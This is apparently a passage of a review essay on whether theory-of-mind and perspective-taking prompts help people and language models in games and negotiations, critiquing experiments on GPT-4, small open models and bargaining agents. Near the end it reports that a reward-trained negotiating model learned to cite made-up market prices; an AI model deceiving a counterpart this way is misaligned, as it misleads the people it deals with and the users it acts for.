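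Direct replications of Galinsky and colleagues' experiments are hard to find, but related work offers some support. In *Perspective Taking as a Means to Overcome Motivational Barriers in Negotiations*, Trötschel, Hüffmeier and colleagues (2011) recommend perspective taking as a way to avoid partial impasses, where negotiators leave some issues unsettled. Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder* reports on research led by Debra Gilin, one of Galinsky's co-authors, which found uses for both perspective taking and empathy.

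The closest recent test, *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* (Cantiani, van Beest and Erle, 2025), reports less encouraging results from two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,446 participants. Three players represent transport companies with loads of four, three and two tons, and any group whose loads total at least five tons can share a bonus of 9,000 euros. The other players often leave out the largest company because they expect it to demand the most. Before the negotiation, the player representing that company received a tip either to consider the others' perspectives or to focus on their own. The other two received neutral text of the same length.

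Players given the perspective-taking tip proposed larger coalitions and offered their partners more money, but they earned no more themselves. A pilot with 47 groups had suggested an economic benefit, with the largest company in 55% of winning coalitions after the perspective-taking tip and 34% after the other tip. That benefit didn't appear in the main experiments, which had about 240 groups each. Galinsky and colleagues tested 20 to 28 pairs per instruction, roughly the scale of the pilot, so their effects could also shrink in a larger study.

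In previous research with this game, players who reported more perspective taking earned more. Cantiani and colleagues also found that the tip helped people who actively engaged with it, but those people may be better negotiators anyway. So even if people who are good at perspective taking negotiate better, that doesn't show that telling people to take their counterpart's perspective will help.

### From people to language models

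These effect sizes can't be used to predict how a prompt will affect a language model. People need time, motivation and attention to consider another viewpoint, so a reminder can make a difference even to someone who is good at it. A model might already discuss its counterpart whenever it reasons before answering, and then the reminder would add little. Empathy instructions presumably affect people's offers partly through their feelings. The same words could make a model's offers more generous without anything comparable happening, perhaps because generous behavior often accompanies such language in its training text. Reactive egoism depends on people being suspicious of their competitors, but a model might instead expect too much cooperation.

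Galinsky and colleagues' 76 gas-station pairs contained 152 different people, whereas 152 runs of one model may share the same tendencies and mistakes, and another model may respond differently. But an experimenter can restart a model from the same point in a negotiation, once with the instruction and once without it, which is impossible with a human buyer who has already heard about the sailing trip.

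## Experiments in coordination games and social dilemmas

Battle of the Sexes is a good first test of a theory-of-mind prompt because the best choice depends on what the other player will do. Akata and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when they began in 2023. They first had GPT-4 and four other models play one another in 1,224 games of ten rounds each, drawn from six families of two-player, two-option games. GPT-4 did best overall, with 85% of the points it would have earned if both players had always chosen what was best for it. It scored 99% in games where the same outcome is best for both players and 87% in the prisoner's dilemma family, but only 80% in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes.

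### Taking turns

People who play Battle of the Sexes repeatedly often end up taking turns between the two events. Akata and colleagues wrote a program that did this, starting with the event GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred event in every round, so it met the program only half the time and earned 50 points over ten rounds. Alternating with the program would have earned it 85. GPT-4 played the same way when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, counted points as dollars or coins, or presented the game as a cooking competition.

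GPT-4 could predict the pattern but didn't choose its own moves accordingly. When the researchers asked for the program's next move, GPT-4 gave the right answer from round 5 onwards. When they presented the same history as a game between two other players, it was right from round 3.

With predict-then-act prompting, GPT-4 first predicted the program's move, then considered its own possible actions and their outcomes, and then chose. It started to alternate in round 5 (round 6 in the version that Akata and colleagues released in 2023). If it made its usual choice in the first four rounds, the prompt raised its total by 21 points, from 50 to 71, and the program's total by 30, from 35 to 65.

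This is weak evidence about the effect of the prediction itself. Without the prompt, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, roughly one word, so it had no room to reason. The prompt added both a prediction and a comparison of outcomes. Akata and colleagues didn't test a version that let GPT-4 reason freely without mentioning the other player. They also set the model to always give its most likely answer, so the simulation is closer to one observation than to a sample, because repeating the game would produce much the same moves.

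### GPT-4 with human partners

Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people online, and each played ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4. One group played both games against the plain version, and the other played both against a version that predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. Participants knew only that the other player might be a person or an artificial agent, and they guessed which after each game.

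In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the version of GPT-4 that predicted first (standardized effect 0.33, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.51). The people's own scores were also higher (standardized effect 0.74, 95% interval 0.32 to 1.15). The two players earn 17 points between them whenever they choose the same event, so the pairs must have earned more in total, but we can't tell from the published comparison how much of the increase went to GPT-4.

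In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, by 0.24 (0.05 to 0.42), but people's scores did not clearly change (0.10, interval −0.31 to 0.51), even though mutual cooperation earns a high score. One possible explanation is that some people who had been earning 10 points by defecting against a cooperative GPT-4 now earned 8 by cooperating with it.

People were also more likely to think the version that predicted first was human. The estimate is 0.54, which is outside the printed interval of 0.05 to 0.42. That interval is identical to the one for mutual cooperation, which suggests a copying mistake.

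### Newer models and the inspection game

GPT-4 is now more than three years old and lacks the built-in reasoning that most current models do before they reply. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested models between August and October 2025 and found large benefits from the same kind of prompt in a different game.

In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that learned from the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the employee. An employee who does the same thing every time is therefore easy to beat. Each model played about 50 runs per condition.

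| Model | Average payoff, choice only | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

All three models that received the prompt earned much more with it, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as the 67 people who played the same game. Sohail and colleagues conclude that the prompt works by improving predictive reasoning about the opponent, but only GPT-4.1's predictions support that. Gemini's predictions were less accurate than random guessing, yet its payoff rose by more than half.

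This could happen if some correct predictions are worth more points than others, so that a player can be wrong most of the time and still do well. Or the prompt may have stopped the models from repeating themselves. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, but the correlation (0.74) is across only eight groups, one of them human. If switching is what helped, an instruction to be less predictable might have worked equally well.

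GPT-5, which reasons before answering by default, earned more without a prompt about the employer than Gemini and DeepSeek did with one. This suggests that general reasoning can provide much of the prompt's benefit. Sohail and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 with the prompt, so we can't tell whether the prompt would have helped it further.

### Predictions in the prisoner's dilemma

An accurate forecast can also make an agent less cooperative. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated after that first round. In case it hadn't understood the pattern, the researchers then told it in advance what the program would do. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points against a player who will cooperate regardless.

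Telling GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes had the opposite effect, and it began cooperating again, in round 3 in the 2023 version. This information gave GPT-4 an explanation for the program's past defection, and perhaps a reason to forgive it, but not a prediction of its next move. Asking an agent why its counterpart acted as it did may therefore have quite different effects from asking what the counterpart will do.

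Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf, in *Theory of Mind in Prisoner’s Dilemma with Small LLMs*, ran tournaments with and without asking the models to predict the opponent's action. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 5 while the other player got nothing. Three models of about 3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) played one another and seven fixed strategies, including always defecting, copying the opponent's last move, and cooperating until the opponent first defects. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters played only the fixed strategies, so their point totals are smaller.

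| Model | Cooperation, no request | Cooperation, with request | Points, no request | Points, with request | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9% | 7.8% | 2,421 | 2,210 | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66.2% | 48.5% | 2,555 | 2,058 | 81% |
| Falcon 3 3B | 90.3% | 0.0% | 2,081 | 2,228 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 54.3% | 862 | 889 | 79% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 68.9% | 73.7% | 841 | 686 | 63% |
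| Falcon 7B | 51.4% | 57.4% | 882 | 875 | 79% |

All three of the smallest models cooperated less when they also had to predict. Falcon 3B went from cooperating in nine rounds out of ten to never cooperating, and rose from eighth to second place among the ten players. But its score increased by only 147 points, and the combined score of all ten players fell from 23,135 to 20,011. Llama 3B moved up from fourth place to third even though its score fell by 211 points, because other players' scores fell more. Gunal and colleagues say both models benefited, which is true of their ranks but not of Llama's score.

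The larger models changed much less. Each appears, from its scores, to have played only 350 rounds per condition, so the shifts in their cooperation amount to 12 to 21 rounds and could easily be noise. Qwen 7B's lower score may be a real effect. After a round in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, it cooperated again 95% of the time with the request and 59% without it, which benefited its opponents.

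Gunal and colleagues interpret the drop in cooperation as distrust, and Llama 3B did predict defection 97% of the time. This pattern resembles reactive egoism in people. But the prompt asked each model for its own action before its prediction and forbade any reasoning. Because language models write their answers in order, the action couldn't draw on a written prediction. The prompt also changed the answer from one word to a list of two and included an example in which both players cooperate. With models this small, the change of format alone might alter their play. So the tournaments show that mentioning the opponent's next move can greatly change behavior, but they don't test the effect of predicting that move first.

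### When both partners model each other

Two agents can fail to coordinate because each is thinking about the other. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu and colleagues had two language-model agents choose repeatedly between options A and B without communicating. Each agent scored 5 points when they chose differently and nothing when they chose the same, up to a maximum of 75 points.

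Mu and colleagues fixed each agent's depth of reasoning through the way they built it. A zero-order agent chose without predicting its partner's move. A first-order agent predicted what a zero-order partner would choose and then took the other option. A second-order agent assumed that its partner was first-order and chose to fit that. These are the average scores when agents could see their partner's previous choice:

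| | Zero-order partner | First-order partner | Second-order partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order agent | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| First-order agent | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Second-order agent | 0 | 75 | 0 |

Two zero-order agents kept making the same choice as each other and scored zero. Adding a prediction step to one of them solved the problem completely, but adding it to both brought the score back to zero. Each first-order agent predicted that the other would keep its choice, so both switched and collided again, like the couple who each go to the other's favourite event.

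The same pattern appeared when two agents had to pass each other on a small grid. In the easier layout, pairs whose depths differed by exactly one finished in about 6 steps. The other pairs averaged between 23 and 30 steps, and the limit was 30. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, pairs with compatible depths finished the task in 44 to 51 steps, compared with 84 to 100 for the rest. In the A-or-B game, letting agents see a count of all their partner's past choices helped the incompatible pairs a little, but none averaged more than 22 points.

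This comparison is cleaner than most because extra computation can't explain the result. Two first-order agents do more reasoning than a first-order agent paired with a zero-order one, yet they do much worse. All the agents in a given version of the game also had the same memory. However, the results of 0 and 75 depend on a rather rigid design, in which each agent settles on one prediction and responds to it. An ordinary theory-of-mind prompt doesn't fix a model's depth of reasoning, and two agents that behave somewhat randomly would sometimes coordinate by luck. Still, a developer who gives every agent in a system the same prompt has some reason to worry that they will coordinate poorly.

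To address this, Mu and colleagues use an agent that estimates its partner's reasoning depth as they play. It predicts the partner's next move under three assumptions, that the partner is zero-order, first-order or second-order, and counts how often each assumption leads to a wrong prediction. It then responds to the move predicted by the assumption with the best record so far. This agent also has more memory and makes more predictions than a fixed-depth agent, so a better score wouldn't be due to flexible depth alone.

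Strong models may adapt to an opponent without being prompted to predict its moves. Sohail and colleagues also had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. Without such a prompt, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each program and outperformed the human participants.

### Agents with a built-in step for modelling others

The adaptive agent is one of several systems that model other players as a separate step in a longer procedure. An early example, Suspicion-Agent (2023), had GPT-4 reason about its opponent's cards and beliefs in a small poker game. Hypothetical Minds (2024) generated several hypotheses about another player's strategy, used them to predict that player's moves, and kept or revised them depending on how accurate those predictions were. Because such a system relies on a record of past predictions, removing the modelling step also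 removes some memory and several calls to the language model, which makes it hard to tell what the modelling contributed.

Researchers usually approach this problem with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what the part was doing. The most informative set of comparisons is in Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and included an arm that adds computation without adding any instruction about the partner. These are its average scores in Overcooked, over 30 games in each of three kitchens:

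| What the agent had | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual reasoning | 94.7 | |
| Prompt to reason about the partner's observations, goals and next actions | 96.4 | +1.7 |
| Prompt to work out the partner's perspective first, then act | 96.7 | +2.0 |
| Three separate lines of reasoning and a majority vote | 98.7 | +4.0 |
| The method for adapting to the partner's depth | 98.9 | +4.2 |
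| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 | +2.9 |
| ToM2Vec training | 106.7 | +12.0 |
| The partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 | +23.0 |

The theory-of-mind prompt raised the average by 1.7 points, but in the most cramped kitchen it lowered the score from 90.0 to 86.7. Having the agent reason three times and take a vote did slightly better, although this method never mentions the partner. The two are too close to rank with confidence, but there is no sign that thinking about the partner helped more than thinking for longer. The last row shows that knowing what the partner would do could have helped a lot, but the prompt barely improved the agent's predictions. When Sivakumaran and colleagues tested the agents on their partner's next action, the prompted agent was right 56.3% of the time and the plain agent 55.3%.

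The prompted and voting agents also scored about the same in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The plain agent scored 8.9 out of 25, the prompted agent 9.6 and the voting agent 9.5. In a chase game where two agents try to trap a third, the prompt raised the success rate from 67% to 100%, but over only six games. In a companion game about escaping a pursuer, the success rate stayed at 75%.

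Similarly, *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues studied a human-agent team in a shared workspace and found that theory-of-mind capabilities improved understanding but not the team's performance.

ToM2Vec's larger improvement comes from training. While two copies of the model play together, the method condenses the partner's written reasoning into ten vectors, which are lists of numbers from the model's internal workings. It then trains the agent to produce similar vectors from what the agent itself can see. In a real game, the agent produces its ten vectors first, then continues reasoning from them. Sivakumaran and colleagues suggest that vectors can represent several possibilities about the partner at once, whereas a sentence tends to express only one.

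The comparison with training in words supports the choice of vectors, because both methods learn from the partner's reasoning. It doesn't isolate the effect of modelling the partner, since some of the 12 points could come from practice on thousands of positions from the game. Separating the two would take another arm with the same amount of training and the same ten vectors but a different target, such as the agent's own plan. The improvement does carry over to partners the agent never trained with. With GPT-5.4 as the partner, the team's average score rose by 17.3 points when ToM2Vec replaced plain Qwen3-8B.

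In a six-party negotiation, ToM2Vec agents reached successful deals 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the plain agent and 68% for the prompted agent. Sivakumaran and colleagues also call the increase over the plain agent significant, but neither difference was significant in their appendix's test (p = 0.078 against the plain agent and 0.607 against the prompted agent), so 100 negotiations weren't enough to tell the methods apart.

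*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of a theory-of-mind prompt from the effect of the training around it. On every turn, its agent, based on Qwen3-4B, fills in a template stating what the opponent intended by its last move, what the opponent expects the agent to do now, what the agent intends, and what the opponent will do next. During training, a copy of the original model compares these statements with what the opponent wrote and did. The agent receives credit for accurate statements as well as for good results in the game.

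Training raised the model's score from 58.5 to 80.2 in a miniature version of Hanabi and from about 70 to over 90 in a three-card poker game (higher is better). When He and colleagues repeated the Hanabi training with the template but without the credit for accurate statements, the agent no longer improved on the baselines, so filling in statements about the other player did little on its own.

He and colleagues didn't run the opposite ablation, which would keep the training and remove the template. A rival method, MARSHAL, gives a rough idea of the result because it trains a model of the same size through self-play without explicitly modelling the opponent's reasoning. It scored 77.1 in miniature Hanabi, so most of the improvement there seems achievable without the template. In the poker game it scored only about 75, so the template and its checks may matter more when an opponent has a reason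 to bluff. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as whether the players share one model.

Giving too much credit for accurate statements can also hurt play. When He and colleagues raised the weight of this credit from 0.2 to 0.3, the final Hanabi return fell from 2.37 to 1.81 out of 4. The higher weight gave the agent more credit for matching its partner's reasoning and relatively less for playing well.

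### The same request in different games

If telling a model to infer its counterpart's goals only improved its forecasts of the counterpart's moves, the effect should be largest in games where the best move depends on that forecast and absent in games where it doesn't. The results only partly match this prediction.

| Game | Does the best move in a round depend on the other player's move? | Effect of asking for a prediction |
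|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Yes | GPT-4 began taking turns with a program and coordinated more often with people |
| Inspection game | Yes | Higher payoffs for three models, including one that predicted worse than chance |
| Choosing different options | Yes | Full marks if one agent predicts, zero if both do so at the same depth |
| Overcooked | Often | A small gain, no larger than from extra reasoning |
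| Prisoner's dilemma | No | Slightly more cooperation between GPT-4 and people; much less among three very small models |

The prisoner's dilemma is the clearest exception, because the prompt produced one of the largest changes in behavior in these experiments, and the direction of the change differed between models. The prompt must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making the models treat the game as more of a contest or more of a partnership, or just by changing the format of the answer. The inspection game is a different kind of exception, because payoffs improved whether or not the forecasts were any good.

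In the games where predicting the other player should help, the best evidence for a benefit comes from models that otherwise had to answer with little or no written reasoning. In Overcooked, where the plain agent already reasoned before acting, most of the benefit disappeared. This could be due to the game or the small model, but we would also expect it if the prompt helped mainly by getting models to think before they moved.

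## Experiments in bargaining

The ultimatum games that Yadav and colleagues ran make it easier to separate the effect of thinking about the other player from the effect of thinking in general. Before moving, some players were not asked to reason, and others were told to think step by step. The rest answered questions about their own state of mind, the other player's, or both. Six models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, played 450 games each, and both players in a game were always the same model with the same kind of prompt. Two of the models, o3-mini and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, reason before they answer even when the prompt doesn't ask them to.

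Each player also had one of the three assigned characters (greedy, fair or selfless), and all nine pairings appeared equally often. Every proposer had instructions to maximize its share of the money, which conflicts with the selfless character.

### Distance from the expected share

The main outcome is a deviation score, the number of dollars between a player's actual share and the nearest share expected of a person with the same character. A greedy proposer is expected to open by keeping at least $7 of the $10, a fair one $5, and a selfless one at most $3. A greedy responder is expected to accept only $6 or more, a fair one $5, and a selfless one $4 or less. A fair proposer that keeps $9 scores 4, while a greedy proposer scores 0 whether it keeps $7 or $9.

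A proposer can score better while earning less, since a selfless proposer that gives away all ten dollars gets a perfect score of 0. The expected shares are rules of thumb that Yadav and colleagues based on earlier research, and there is much less research on selfless players than on fair ones.

The scale is reversed for refusals, on the theory that a player should refuse offers that are far from the norm. This led to odd results in a later test with Claude Opus 4.8, in which selfless proposers offered fair responders the whole $10. The responders refused for three or four rounds on average before accepting, and those refusals got the highest possible score of 5.

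Here are the effects of each prompt compared with chain of thought, in dollars:

| Prompt | Proposers' opening offers (lower is better) | Responders' acceptances (lower is better) | Responders' refusals (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | −0.140 | +0.258 | −0.387 |
| Questions about oneself | −0.120 | −0.172 | +0.047 |
| Questions about the other player | −0.164 | −0.031 | −0.143 |
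| Both sets of questions | −0.139 | −0.253 | −0.208 |

The first-order prompt, which asks about the other player, brought proposers 16 cents closer to the norm than chain of thought did. Asking for no reasoning brought them 14 cents closer than chain of thought. The first-order prompt therefore looks good here mostly because chain of thought did badly, and its advantage over no reasoning is about 2 cents.

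The prompts made more difference to which offers responders accepted. Responders given both sets of questions were 25 cents closer to the norm than with chain of thought, and with no reasoning they were 26 cents further away. Little of this improvement seems to come from thinking about the proposer. Questions about the proposer alone moved responders 3 cents closer to the norm, while questions about the responder itself moved them 17 cents closer. A responder with a character to play may play it better after writing down what that character wants.

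Even these differences could be noise. Games with the same model, prompt and characters tend to turn out alike, so Yadav and colleagues re-fitted their analysis with a mixed-effects model to allow for this. Seven of the eight significant effects of the reasoning method then lost their significance. The remaining effect was the first-order prompt's 16-cent advantage over chain of thought, which does not show whether the prompt beats using no reasoning method. With a looser definition of fairness, which lets a fair proposer keep anything between $3 and $7, the no-reasoning condition came out ahead of the first-order prompt, by 11 cents to 7.

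Yadav and colleagues nevertheless conclude that theory-of-mind reasoning brings agents closer to human norms and that the first-order version benefits proposers. A safer conclusion is that the assigned characters affected how agents played, while the prompts may not have. Replacing a fair proposer with a selfless one moved responders' acceptances $1.36 further from the norm, several times the effect of any prompt, and that result held after the re-fit.

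Three of the researchers also read 162 samples of the models' reasoning to check whether it fitted the assigned character and the move that followed. Reasoning under the first-order prompt fitted worst, probably because the prompt led players to write about the other player and leave out themselves. For example, a selfless responder justified accepting an offer by discussing the proposer's fair intentions, without mentioning its own wish to give. The readers often disagreed about whether the reasoning fitted the character, so this is only weak evidence that a theory-of-mind prompt could backfire on a delegate, which must keep its user's interests in view.

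### Who got the money

The payouts are more informative for someone who wants an agent to bargain for them. Every deal in this game is worth $10 in total, so a prompt can only move money between the players or change how often they reach a deal.

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 shows the first of these effects. When a greedy proposer faced a selfless responder, it kept an average of $9.00 with no added reasoning, $7.75 with chain of thought, $6.95 with questions about itself, and $7.30 with questions about the responder. Nearly all of these games ended with the first offer, so the proposer was giving up money without the responder bargaining for it. The proposer's deviation score barely reflects this, because keeping any amount from $7 up satisfies the norm for a greedy proposer.

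More generous offers can be sensible when a proposer doesn't know who it is dealing with, but they don't seem to have been necessary here, since greedy responders also accepted low offers. Every game against greedy responders ended in a deal, and the proposer kept $8.80 with no added reasoning and $7.30 when prompted with questions about the responder. Chain of thought and introspection also made the proposer more generous, so the effect probably comes from writing out reasons, which may make it more likely to mention fairness, rather than from attention to the other player.

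Yadav and colleagues later ran a smaller test on newer models. They compared no reasoning with the combined prompt, which asks about both players, and ran ten games for each pairing. These are the average amounts that greedy proposers earned, counting a failed negotiation as zero:

| Model | Responder | No reasoning | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fair | $5.00 | $5.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Greedy | $5.00 | $4.90 |
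| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selfless | $8.50 | $5.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fair | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Greedy | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Selfless | $9.00 | $8.90 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Fair | $7.40 | $5.60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Greedy | $6.60 | $5.30 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Selfless | $6.00 | $7.80 |

The prompt barely changed how Claude Opus 4.8 played. Its greedy proposers made opening offers in the greedy range, argued with fair and greedy responders until about the fifth round, and then split the money evenly. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the test, also ended close to an even split when both players were greedy.

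Gemini 2.5 Pro's play changed a great deal in one pairing, greedy proposers against selfless responders. The proposers still opened by asking for at least $7, but the responders, who had accepted almost at once without the prompt, now refused two or three times on average and ended up with $4.50 instead of $1.50. Perhaps writing down that the proposer was greedy made them less willing to give in. Because both sides received the prompt, a user whose agent was the proposer would have earned $3 less per game.

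For GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the four models, the prompt also affected whether the players reached a deal. When the proposer was selfless, they reached one in 11 of 30 games without reasoning and in 19 of 30 with the combined prompt. When both players were selfless, Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, from 5 deals in 10 games to 10. In these games the prompt increased the players' combined gains instead of shifting gains from one player to the other. However, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 10 deals to 8 when both players were selfless. The test didn't include chain of thought, so any written reasoning might have had the same effects.

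### Inferring preferences in talks with six parties

Inferring a counterpart's goals should be more useful in negotiations over several issues, because the parties can trade concessions on issues they value differently. An early experiment on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supports this to some extent. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over a project such as an airport. There were five issues to settle and 720 possible deals. Each agent had secret scores for the options and a minimum acceptable total. A deal passed if it met the minimum of at least five parties, including the company proposing the project and the party that held a veto. About 55 of the possible deals met this condition.

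The agents took 24 turns, after which the company made a final offer. Before speaking, an agent worked through a private list of steps. In the longest version, it calculated its own score for the deals already proposed, inferred the other parties' preferences, generated candidate deals, selected one, and planned its next turn. Abdelnabi and colleagues then removed steps to see which ones mattered.

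GPT-4 did best when the prompt left out the calculation and the candidate deals but kept the instruction to infer the other parties' preferences, and 81% of negotiations succeeded. Removing that instruction too reduced success to 60% and agreement among all six parties from 33% to 15%. With GPT-3.5, removing the same instruction from the full list reduced success from 20% to zero.

This comparison is better than most because the agents still reasoned about the deal in both arms. But with only 20 runs per version, the drop for GPT-4 amounts to about four negotiations and could be chance. The weaker model also shows a drop, which makes chance somewhat less likely.

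Other steps in the prompt had effects at least as large, some of them harmful. With the full list of steps, GPT-4 succeeded 15% of the time. Removing the step that generated candidate deals raised this to 45%, and removing the calculation of earlier scores raised it to 81%. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the candidate step led agents towards deals that scored high for themselves, which the other parties were less likely to accept. The value of inferring preferences may therefore depend on the rest of the prompt, and repeated reminders of the agent's own score might cancel it out.

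These agents also had instructions to accommodate the other parties and to prefer any acceptable deal to none. For an agent with that goal, knowing what others want leads fairly directly to a better proposal. The experiment measured how often the group agreed, not whether inferring others' goals got an agent more for itself, so it provides little evidence about an agent that has to get a good price on someone's behalf.

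### A small model that bargained worse

Hua and colleagues measured the agent's own payoff. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, and their prompt required the agent to infer the counterpart's preferences, then act, then anticipate the reaction. They tested it in the campsite negotiation, the job interview, the Craigslist haggling and a fourth game, Deal-or-No-Deal. In Deal-or-No-Deal, two agents divide books, hats and balls that each values differently, and the full set is worth 10 points to each agent.

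The score, called utility, runs from 0 to 1. In Craigslist it is the agent's portion of the range between the listing price and the buyer's target. In the other three games, the researchers first compare the agent's result with a reference deal that is both fair and efficient, since some pairs of preferences make a good result much easier to get than others. If z is the agent's result as a fraction of the most it could get, and m is the same fraction for the reference deal, then

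utility = [s((z − m)/0.2) − s(−m/0.2)] / [s((1 − m)/0.2) − s(−m/0.2)]

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve. Suppose that the reference deal is worth 0.6. An agent that gets 0.6 scores 0.54, one that gets 0.5 scores 0.40, and one that gets 0.3 scores only 0.16. The curve is steepest around the reference deal, so small concessions there are costly. Talks that run out of time score zero.

| Game | Untrained | Untrained, with the prompt | Trained on actions | Trained on actions and reasoning about the counterpart |
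|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| Campsite | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

The prompt alone made the untrained model worse in every game and lowered its average utility from 0.454 to 0.353. The job interview had by far the largest drop, from 0.476 to 0.221. This drop isn't noise, since repeated runs of the untrained model in that game differed by only about 0.03. The theory would suggest the opposite result, because this is the game where an agent has the most to gain from knowing the other side's priorities.

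Hua and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's poor forecasts. The untrained model inferred preferences with 62% accuracy but correctly predicted the counterpart's next action only about 54% of the time, and in their view the prompt exposes this weakness without fixing it. This explanation may be partly right, but the agent writes its forecast after choosing its action, so a bad forecast could only have misled it in later turns.

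The model may have had a different problem to begin with. The untrained model was a weak negotiator. As a buyer on Craigslist, it typically opened at its own target price, and more than half of its messages revealed that price. In one case, it offered its target of $209 for an item listed at $275, met some resistance and then paid the full $275. A better idea of what the seller wanted wouldn't have helped much there, and an agent that concedes so readily might concede even more after writing out the seller's wishes.

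A more mundane explanation is that a model of this size has trouble keeping track of a contract while filling in a three-part template. This would fit the large drop in the job interview, which has the most to keep track of. Testing this would have required another arm with an equally demanding template about something else, such as the agent's own priorities. Without that comparison, the result is good evidence against giving this prompt to this model, but weaker evidence that thinking about the counterpart hurt its performance.

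### Training on the same reasoning

The same sequence became useful when Hua and colleagues trained the model on it. They had GPT-5.2 produce example negotiations that included its inferences and forecasts along with its actions. They then fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the full examples and another on the actions alone. Average utility was 0.546 with the reasoning and 0.500 without it. When a single model learned all four games together, the figures were 0.525 and 0.495.

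Training on the reasoning did better in all four games, but more than half of the average gain comes from Craigslist, where utility rose by 0.107. The gains in Deal-or-No-Deal and the campsite negotiation were 0.016 and 0.020, which are close to the variation between runs. Craigslist is a dispute over price alone, so every extra dollar for the buyer came from the seller. In the games where understanding the counterpart better could have benefited both sides, the evidence that it had any effect is much weaker.

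The comparison also doesn't include a model trained on reasoning that never mentions the counterpart. GPT-5.2's explanations may teach a small model a lot about bargaining in general, such as when to hold firm, which could account for some of the 0.046.

A model may not need explicit reasoning about its counterpart to bargain well. In the main part of their work, Hua and colleagues trained the same small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for the utility of the final deal. These versions averaged 0.584 across the four games, compared with 0.546 for the ones that imitated the written reasoning. The two methods differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, and the Craigslist version also began by imitating examples. But the reward-trained models improved without having to state what the other side wanted. They learned to open lower, protect the issues that mattered most to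 them and reject bad offers. In Craigslist, the model also learned to cite made-up market prices, which users might not want from a model negotiating for them.

### Predicting a reaction and knowing a preference

Hua and colleagues also compared versions of the model saved at different points in training to see which part of the reasoning went with better results. Versions that predicted the counterpart's next action more accurately tended to get better deals, while accuracy about the counterpart's preferences had little relation to utility.

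Knowing that a seller wants a high price helps a buyer little, because every seller does. How a particular seller reacts to an offer also depends on its patience, alternatives and bargaining style.

However, this is a correlation, and Hua and colleagues don't give its size. One of at least three other possible explanations is that training improved forecasts and bargaining separately, since the model was learning both from the same examples. Better forecasts would then accompany better deals without causing them.

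Better offers could also make the forecasts more accurate, because the agent has to predict the reaction to its own planned move. A sensible offer late in the talks will probably be accepted, whereas the reaction to a confused one is hard to predict. A model that learned to make better offers might therefore look like a better forecaster even if it had not improved at forecasting.

Training raised the accuracy of next-action predictions by about 30 percentage points, but it raised the accuracy of preference inference only from 62% to between 63% and 71%. A skill that barely varies between versions of a model can't show much of a relationship with anything, so the lack of a correlation doesn't mean that knowing the counterpart's preferences is useless. Raising accuracy from 62% to 100% might matter a great deal, and researchers can test this by giving the agent the preferences outright.

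A stronger test of the forecasts would change only the forecasts. For example, before the agent chose its move, researchers could replace its forecast with a correct one in some negotiations and a wrong one in others. If forecasts matter, the agent should get better deals with the correct forecasts and worse deals with the wrong ones.

### A prompt that helped in open-ended conversations

Small models don't always do worse with a theory-of-mind prompt. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, tested such a prompt on Sotopia, a collection of 90 social situations in which two agents have private goals. In one situation, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to share and the other wants to keep. The researchers classify 28 of the situations as negotiations, 36 as cooperative, and the rest as persuasion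 or outright conflict.

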